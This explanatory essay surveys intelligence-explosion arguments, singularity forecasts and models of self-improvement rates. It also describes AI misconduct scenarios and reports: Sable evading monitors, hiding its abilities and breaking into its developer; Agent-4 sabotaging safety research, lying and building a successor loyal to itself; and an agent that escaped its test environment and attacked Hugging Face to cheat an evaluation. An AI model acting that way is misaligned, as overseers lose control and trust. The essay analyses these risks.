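# The singularity and the individual: intelligence explosion scenarios, the evidence for them, and how people are advised to respond

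## What do "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point beyond which technical change, driven by intelligence greater than our own, would make the future very hard to predict. Most versions of the idea depend on a narrower one, the intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly because machines design better machines. Mathematicians raised both possibilities in the 1950s and 1960s, and novelists and futurists later popularized them. By 2026, companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) were writing about self-improving machines as something to prepare for.

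"Singularity" and "intelligence explosion" have never had agreed meanings. Some writers use "singularity" for fast technical progress in general, some for the arrival of minds whose actions we cannot predict, and some for a process in which machines design better machines, which then design better ones still. Someone deciding whether to save for a pension or retrain for a new career needs to know which of these a writer is predicting, because each would change their life in a different way and at a different speed.

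### Good's argument

The thought that machines might overtake us is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that a thinking machine would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a line that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places early in a timeline of such arguments. The classic reason to expect the overtaking to be sudden comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

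1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. People will one day build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
4. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and better machines than itself.
5. *Hidden premise:* each improvement makes the next one easy enough that the gains do not shrink away.
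6. *Conclusion:* there will be an intelligence explosion, and it will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he left a premise unstated. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), shows how much of the argument holds without that premise. Suppose people build a machine that is better at design than they are. It can design something better than anything people can design. People designed the machine, so it can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

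That gives a series in which every machine is more intelligent than the one before, but intelligence can keep rising forever without rising very far. In one of Chalmers's examples, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded without end, those gains approach a total of about 21% above the starting level. If every generation instead improves on the previous one by 10%, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations.

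Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends largely on the missing premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. It could fail because intelligence has an upper limit, because returns diminish as in the example, or because intelligent systems may not be good designers. Chalmers thinks that if anything the gains would grow. David Thorstad disagrees in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that in most fields good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the intelligence explosion, has described the returns on using intelligence to increase intelligence as an open problem.

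Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not assume "intelligence" is one measurable thing. It relies instead on any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and on a link between that ability and the ones we care about. He finds such a link more plausible for doing science than for being happy. He also limits the conclusion to a world without "defeaters", his term for disasters, reluctance and deliberate prevention, which he is inclined to think are the most serious obstacle. On this view, people could stop an explosion that the technology would otherwise allow.

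Survival was part of the subject from the start. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that it would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before those words, as does Ray Kurzweil in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*.

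### Vinge's superhuman minds, Kurzweil's merger

In mathematics, a "singularity" is a point where a quantity has no defined value. For example, 1/x is undefined at zero and grows without limit as x shrinks towards it. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history when he recalled a conversation with his fellow mathematician John von Neumann about accelerating technology and a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

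Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the term its modern use, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He remarked in the essay that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he expected a glut of technology that people would never properly absorb. He described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain.

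Vinge drew an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can imagine "what if" scenarios and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from animals, and that our existing models of the future would be useless. He also distinguished thinking faster from thinking better. A human-like mind on fast hardware would be only "weakly" superhuman. To illustrate the stronger kind, he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at great speed and consider whether a thousand years of dog life would produce a single human insight.

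The essay's subtitle is *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and Vinge mainly meant the survival of the species. He thought that competition between countries and companies would defeat any ban, and that people could not safely confine a mind much faster than theirs, but that they could still influence the starting conditions. His practical suggestions were for researchers, such as designing better ways for people and computers to think together or letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

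Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, uses the word differently. In *The Six Epochs*, the singularity is a period when technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which technology grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period instead of adding a constant amount. He compares this to lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner leaves on holiday, and all of it seven doublings later, a 128-fold increase. He also claims that the growth rate of information technology is itself increasing. He insists that the rates stay finite and that the curve has no mathematical break, though the change would look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced themselves.

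Kurzweil expects people to take part in the singularity, whereas most readers of Vinge would expect to watch it from outside. By 2024, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil was defining the singularity as the event in which people merge with AI by extending their brains with layers of artificial neurons in the cloud, which he expects around 2045. He still uses the word as a metaphor for our present inability to comprehend such a change, but he believes people will improve their own thinking quickly enough to adapt. If he is right, staying alive until then matters a great deal, but on Vinge's account the benefit of living that long is much less clear.

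### Three claims that come apart

Yudkowsky, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the discussion into three schools. The first holds that technical change accelerates because each advance speeds up the next. The second, the "event horizon" school, holds that nobody can predict what happens after minds greater than ours arrive. The third, Good's, holds that machines that improve machines will set off a runaway process. Popular books tend to mix these ideas. Kurzweil's, for example, presents exponential curves alongside a cycle in which machines redesign themselves faster and faster.

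Acceleration can go on for decades with people doing the designing. Kurzweil calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005, and human engineers were in charge of that work throughout. Acceleration doesn't imply a horizon either. In its strong form the claim is that technology follows smooth curves, and a smooth curve is just what a forecaster wants. Someone who trusts the curves enough to name the year 2045 will have some trouble also maintaining that the future is opaque. (Kurzweil does concede that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards.)

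A horizon requires only one kind of mind whose actions we can't predict. Suppose biologists, after a century of slow work, raised a few people far cleverer than anyone now alive, and these people had no interest in making anyone cleverer still. There would be no feedback loop and no general speed-up, but the rest of us would still be poor at predicting what they did next.

A feedback loop can also continue without causing an explosion, as with the shrinking gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The loop doesn't have to involve minds. *Models of singularity* (2011), a survey by the researcher Anders Sandberg, lists "self-improving technology", where better tools speed up the making of better tools, as a meaning of "singularity" separate from the intelligence explosion. An explosion could also follow years of little progress, if somebody found the right method.

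So strong evidence for one claim may be weak evidence for another. Charts showing that computing keeps getting cheaper support acceleration reasonably well, but they are weak evidence for Good's hidden premise. Thorstad illustrates this with transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

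### A mechanism and an outcome

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. The term implies no particular speed. An intelligence explosion is one possible outcome, in which the loop runs fast enough and long enough for AI to far surpass human intelligence. Thorstad calculates that if machine intelligence doubled every two years, which is already very quick, a thousandfold rise would take twenty years. If it doubled every week, the same rise would take ten weeks.

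Writers use two more terms for the start and end of the process. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, though Kurzweil, according to a review on the legal site JD Supra, reserves the term for AI that matches the best human in every field. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Chalmers suggests defining it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

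Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. According to Thorstad, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a takeoff of minutes, hours or days as fast and one of months or years as moderate. Much of the dispute about speed concerns compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI, run it and test research ideas. An AI that does research still needs chips to test its ideas, and new chips require mines, factories and power stations.

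In one version of the singularity, the calculated speed of machines does become infinite. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff asked what would happen if human-level machines took over the design of their own processors. Suppose each doubling of speed takes two years of work, as the designers experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers points out that this "speed explosion" is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since a machine can get faster without getting cleverer, and that the laws of physics would cut the series short.

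### From a technical paper to the headlines

According to Chalmers, academics mostly ignored Good's article, and for decades the discussion went on in internet forums, popular books and workshops. Vinge and then Kurzweil brought the idea to the public. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defended the argument more formally and drew attention to the possibility that machines might become able to make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will. Thorstad credits the hypothesis with leading the effective altruism movement to move charitable money away from global health and towards preventing catastrophe from AI.

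According to the explainer site AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals we intend, no longer use "singularity" much because it has been given so many meanings. Headlines in 2026 are about the mechanism, recursive self-improvement (RSI). In July, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published an explanation of RSI, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026). "Foom" is researchers' slang for the sound of a sudden take-off. In August, *TIME* published *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026), about efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies to automate AI research.

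Journalists and companies often keep "RSI" for the complete loop, in which an AI builds a better version of itself with no human help, so news of this kind is easy to misread. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that nobody had achieved this yet, but that it could arrive before most institutions were ready. A partial loop was already running. Schlak reports that AI had improved small pieces of its own software, including code that affects how quickly a model trains. Zitong Yang, who had just finished a doctorate on the subject at Stanford, told him that people still chose which parts to improve, and that AI was not yet good enough at judging its own results. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist whose start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised more than $650 million to build such systems, put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five. The odds of an explosion must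 be lower than these odds of a loop, unless one takes Good's hidden premise as certain.

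## What futures do the popular writers describe, and how have their dates held up?

Clune's odds were only for AI that improves itself. Popular writers have told stories about what would happen to everybody else, often with dates. In Kurzweil's story, people merge with the machines. In others, the machines kill everyone, or two countries race each other and the outcome could be good or bad, or companies deliver abundance while people stay in charge. Some writers describe a quieter future in which AI becomes very capable without setting off an intelligence explosion.

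### Merger with machines

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and keep accelerating until people and computers essentially merged around 2045, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs: physics and chemistry, life, brains, technology, the merger of people and computers, and the spread of intelligence through the rest of the universe. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he keeps the 2045 date and predicts that microscopic devices in the brain will start linking people to the cloud in the 2030s.

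Ordinary people do better in the future Kurzweil predicts than in any of the others, because they become superintelligent themselves. They have to live long enough to reach it, which is why Kurzweil gives so much health advice.

I find the order of events harder to accept than the technology.

AI reaches human level sixteen years before the merger, so for much of that time most people would share the world with machines that are smarter than they are and still improving. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge thought enhancement might produce superhuman intelligence before AI did, because building on working human minds ought to be easier than working out how to make a mind from nothing. So far, though, AI has advanced much faster than brain implants. The other writers mostly set their catastrophes and windfalls in the period after AI has overtaken people and before people can catch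 up.

### Takeover and extinction

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers use an automated process that adjusts billions of numbers until a modern model's outputs are good, rather than designing the model piece by piece, and they can't tell from those numbers what the model's motives are.

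Training therefore selects for behaviour, and the drives that produce it could be almost anything. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar because it led them to energy-rich food. We later invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories. An AI trained to please people could likewise end up wanting something that merely coincided with pleasing them during training. Once powerful, it would take the resources it needed to get more of that thing. It would harm people without ill will, as we harm orangutans when we clear their forests.

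The middle of the book is a story about how this might happen. AI in Context made a video version and quotes the main steps in a document about its changes to the plot. A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. Sable reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words. It gets through over a trillion of these lists. If each were worth one word, that would take a person about fourteen thousand years. Sable's thinking drifts into a form that Galvanic's alarms fail to catch, and it learns to think in ways that the next day's training will reinforce. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace a smaller model with one they prefer. They also build a specialist AI for biomedicine. A pandemic comes in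 several waves, and by the end humanity is extinct.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know events would go this way. They compare the situation to playing chess against Stockfish, a program that will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves. The comparison works well if there is a contest, but it doesn't show that there will be one. Whether there will be one depends on the claim about drives, to which they devote most of their effort in the book, according to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025).

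Alexander, a blogger who follows AI closely, guesses that the institute puts the chance of extinction at around 95–99%, while his own figure is below 25%. He thinks it is reasonable to object that the argument depends on several assumptions, each of which could fail or take a very long time to come true. But he replies that it is hard to pick probabilities for the steps that leave less than a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare scenario within a decade.

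One detail of the story now has a real counterpart. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude, the company's AI model, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bauschard (2026) reports in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that Yudkowsky commented that people had for decades named this problem as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Claude's part in the work was public, with none of Sable's concealment. This is weak evidence about whether AIs conceal their abilities, because an AI that hid them successfully would leave nothing to report.

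### A race with two endings

The most detailed popular scenario is *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance.

In 2025, AI agents that order food and edit spreadsheets are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its Agent-1 has made algorithmic progress (better methods rather than more computing power) 50% faster, so OpenBrain achieves in a week what would otherwise take a week and a half. In mid-2026, China begins to nationalize its AI research. By the end of the year, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and 10,000 people have protested in Washington.

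AI 2027 has Agent-2 tripling the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027 and Chinese spies stealing it in February. In March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 take over coding, with the output of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because extra coding helps less and less when other parts of research are slow. It becomes 10 times as fast in June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September. By then OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human.

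Agent-4's training rewarded success at tasks, but it reliably rewarded honesty only where the company could check it. Researchers notice that adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some safety work, as if it had been sabotaging that work. They write a memo, which someone leaks in October. The story then splits according to whether a committee of company and government officials decides to keep using Agent-4.

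In the *AI 2027* race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins over politicians by being extremely useful to them. Robot factories multiply through 2028. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that puts a joint successor, loyal to neither country, in charge. People live on a luxurious basic income until mid-2030, when the AI kills them with biological weapons and drones because they are in the way of its expansion.

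The vote in the *AI 2027* slowdown ending is also 6–4, but in favour of slowing down. Staff cut the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, question the copies separately and catch them in contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and build Safer-1, which must reason in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, against 70-fold for Agent-4, so the government gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power to protect the lead. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and a treaty with China follows in July. By 2029 there are cures for many diseases, fusion power and a generous basic income. A committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs.

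To an ordinary household, the two endings look much alike until the last year. Both say, in almost the same sentences, that AI takes people's jobs and manages the change so well that they are happy to be replaced. Someone living comfortably in 2029 would have little way of telling which ending they were in. The public has its main influence in October 2027, when outside pressure helps swing the vote towards slowing down.

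### Managed abundance

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), gives a much calmer account in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that it felt less strange than one might expect. He said that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems able to find novel insights would probably follow in 2026, and that robots able to do physical tasks might come in 2027. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. Robots would build more robots and data centres, and the cost of intelligence would fall towards the cost of electricity.

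In Altman's future, whole classes of jobs disappear, but society gets rich quickly enough to consider policies it could never afford before. People find new things to do, partly because they care about other people in a way they don't care about machines. They still love their families and swim in lakes. Altman says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were fake, and he hopes we would think the same of jobs in the far future.

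In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what would still slow it down. Cells take days to grow and trials in people can take years, so he rejects a singularity that transforms the world in seconds or days. But he thinks that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that more talent could find them at least ten times faster. For example, scientists had known of CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

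Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. For ordinary people, the main change would be good health. They might be free of most diseases and, with luck, able to live as long as they want.

The futures in both essays depend on things going right. Amodei describes a world in which everything goes right, and Altman's suggested path begins with solving alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence with the right goals, though they would probably agree that one could cure diseases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, arguing that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine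 when, by default, it clearly won't be.

Another objection applies even if alignment succeeds. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, worries about "handover", in which people live in comfort while AI decides where civilization goes. She asks what democracy would mean then, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. Altman proposes making superintelligence cheap and widely available, with society setting broad limits on its use. That would spread access, but it leaves open how much control people would keep over systems far more capable than they are.

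### Very capable AI without an explosion

Vinge also described a future with no singularity, because brains might be far more powerful than we think or machines might be unable to have minds. Computer hardware would improve until its designs became too complex for anyone to automate the design work, and performance would level off in the early 2000s. Ordinary people would keep their place in the world and have some very powerful devices, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought this future would probably look like a golden age, and also like an end of progress.

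Governments might also prevent an explosion. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 and from the same team as *AI 2027*, recommends a way to do so. In its scenario, the US and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

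Even in the plan, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. So someone who is convinced there will be no explosion still can't conclude that their job is safe.

### How the dates have fared

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, but none was. By 1993 AI enthusiasts were so well known for promising success within thirty years that Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It did not appear before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. AI is now proving theorems that the best mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, so Vinge's prediction looks much better than Good's, but he was predicting minds greater than ours, not just excellence in some fields.

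Kurzweil's dates haven't come due either. He has stuck to 2045 for two decades, and some forecasters now have dates close to his 2029. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. (Automating coding is an easier target than matching people at everything.)

Altman's prediction for 2026 came true. Bauschard describes an OpenAI proof from October about multiplying matrices, the basic operation of modern AI. The proof lowered the best known limit on how fast the number of calculations grows with the size of the matrices, from an exponent of about 2.37 to 2.25, and independent mathematicians have since written up and extended the argument. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Amodei's date is harder to score because he wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as" 2026, which is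 hard to prove wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he was saying it might be one to two years away.

*AI 2027* is unusual because its authors made many specific predictions and then graded them. The title gives the single year they thought most likely for AGI, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the pace in the story. In July they revised that to about 75%. At that pace, something the story puts a year away would take sixteen months.

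In August, they and a colleague put the figure at roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The table gives some individual results from the two reviews.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue of $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
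| China consolidates its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months behind on one index |
| Leading company secure against top cybercriminals by mid-2026 | The authors judge that Anthropic and OpenAI probably fall short |

This is a good record for such a detailed story, but the authors graded it themselves, and some of the grades depend on judgement. For instance, the length of coding task that AI can handle was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against one version of their forecast, but at 0.66 times when measured against a graph they had originally published with an error. They also dropped some older predictions from the August review, including the mid-2025 coding test in the table, so part of the apparent improvement since February may come from grading a different set of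 predictions.

More importantly, the predictions they have graded are the easier ones. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends. From 2027, the story depends on AI speeding up its own development, which they describe as much less predictable. They thought the steps from automated engineering to AI that surpasses all humans could happen up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. A good score so far is a reason to take them seriously as forecasters, but it is weak evidence that runaway progress, or either ending, will follow.

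The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar forecast, "AGI by 2027", in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*. A forum post also titled *Situational Awareness* (2026) scored the essays and, in mid-2026, left that forecast open because AI had not yet shown it could do research from start to finish on its own. That autumn, according to Bauschard, Google's Cogentic system produced six papers in mathematics and computer science with no human involvement after the first prompt.

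Some people say the singularity has already begun. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity," days after an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped from its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI had been able to shut them down. Altman describes the singularity as gradual, so almost any new ability could count as a sign of it, and it is hard to say what would show that he was wrong.

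### "The rapture of the nerds"

Critics' standard joke is that the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", a phrase used in Ken MacLeod's science-fiction novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). The Rapture is the belief of some Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven at the end of the age. In both stories, a great transformation is coming soon, death may be defeated, and a being of immense power will either save us or destroy us. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and admitted that he might wish to become one. Teslo reports that an employee of a leading AI lab casually told her he could see no future for humanity except rule by a hopefully benevolent "AI God".

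The serious version of the charge is that people fear death and want their own time to be the important one, so stories about a singularity would attract believers whether or not they were true. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity, so he might just live to benefit from it. If people believe in a singularity because they hope for one, the number of clever believers is poor evidence that it is coming.

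That is a fair reason to discount the believers' confidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A flood forecast can resemble the story of Noah and still be correct. Good's argument rests on premises about machines and research, and whether they are true doesn't depend on what anyone hopes. The same goes for failed prophecies. Alexander points out that people who cite one failed prediction as proof against all predictions forget that others have succeeded.

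Alexander also offers psychological explanations for both sides. He suspects that many people dismiss the danger from AI because a real danger would change everything, which would be inconvenient. He then imagines a sceptic saying that he worries about AI because he learned about it in his twenties, when everybody needs a crusade. Even if both explanations are right, we would still have to find out whether AI can speed up its own development.

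## What would make self-improvement speed up rather than fade?

When AI does AI research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds research up. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last. Economists have a standard model of these two effects, and in its simplest form, whether progress speeds up or fades depends on one number.

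### The standard model

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, introduces the model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an imaginary company whose hardware can run one AI. The AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Progress fades because the number of papers required triples each time while the number of AIs only doubles.

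Now suppose each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two AIs finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. Ideas still get harder to find in this case, so Thorstad could be right about that and progress could still speed up, as long as the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

The returns parameter, r, measures which of the two is growing faster. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. Write A for software efficiency and R for cumulative research. In suitable units,

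A = R^r

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A. Research therefore accumulates at a rate proportional to A:

dR/dt = kA

where k is a constant. These two equations fix how long each doubling takes compared with the one before:

1. To double A, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. R starts each doubling 2^(1/r) times higher than it started the last one, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research.
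3. Twice as many AIs are now doing that research.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

If r is above 1, that factor is below 1 and the doublings get quicker. If r is below 1, they get slower. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | After that |
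|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | Just under 20 months | Infinite efficiency at about 20.5 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 27 years | Growth keeps slowing |

At r = 2, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.2, then 3, then 2.1, and the infinite series adds up to about 20.5 months. At r = 0.7, the tenth doubling takes more than seven years. Efficiency keeps rising in that case, but more and more slowly, whereas Chalmers's example of shrinking gains levelled off at about 21%.

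A fading loop can still be very fast at first. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Forethought very roughly likens this to current yearly progress from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined, except that the 30-fold gain would start from AI that could already replace human researchers.

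Self-improvement might start fast because AI could give one company a far larger research workforce. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while leading AI companies employ thousands. They calculate this from the roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI can generate a day, allowing half a million for one researcher's working day. They think the true number of researchers could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought, which would make the initial workforce far smaller.

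### What is the value of r?

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the human research effort behind it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1, the border between speeding up and fading. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a new estimate and lists other published ones.

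| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, separate analysis | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly from the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. Two of the ranges include both r = 0.7 and r = 2, which gave 27 years and 20 months respectively in the worked example.

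Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate what would follow if the higher estimates were right. They average results from three areas of AI research and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last, and within about a year and a half progress would be ten times faster than today.

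Their calculation assumes that r stays the same and that no other bottleneck appears. It also assumes that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. Economists usually assume the pace would less than double, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With the same r, the simple model above takes about two years to reach a tenfold speed-up, so this assumption affects when the speed-up happens more than whether it happens.

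The data's weakness matters more. Some studies measure research effort by counting the people who publish papers in a field, though it is unclear where a field ends. Most measure how much compute it takes to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, so some gains counted as software progress may have needed the extra hardware.

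That last problem could be severe. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Tadepalli uses, retrained older model designs with and without later innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, and the other changes contributed a factor of only 2.6. If the smaller factor were the right measure for a world with fixed hardware, r would be about 0.1 and the loop would fade almost at once.

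There are errors in the other direction too. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Counting researchers also ignores the possibility that a better researcher can do what no number of worse ones could. The central estimates are near or above 1, which I treat as some evidence, but not enough to be confident that self-improvement would speed up or that it would fade.

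### Can growth really run to infinity?

At r = 2, the standard model reaches infinite efficiency on a definite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote. The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some physical limit would stop it first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that the mathematical case for an asymptote is also weaker than it looks.

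The standard equations assume that every improvement feeds back instantly, but an AI has to design a successor, train it and put it to work before the successor can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

Suppose that each round of self-improvement takes three months and that an AI with ability A produces a successor with ability A + A². Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and reaches 3,263,442 after a year. If the same rule applied continuously, ability would become infinite after about six weeks. With three-month rounds it never does, because there are only finitely many rounds before any date and each adds a finite amount.

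To reach infinity by some date, the loop has to run infinitely many times before then. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If the first trip through the loop takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the last, all of them fit into a year. Solomonoff's four-year series of ever-faster processors works the same way. But if the trips take 6 months, then 3, then 2, then 1.5 (six months divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote, however much each trip adds.

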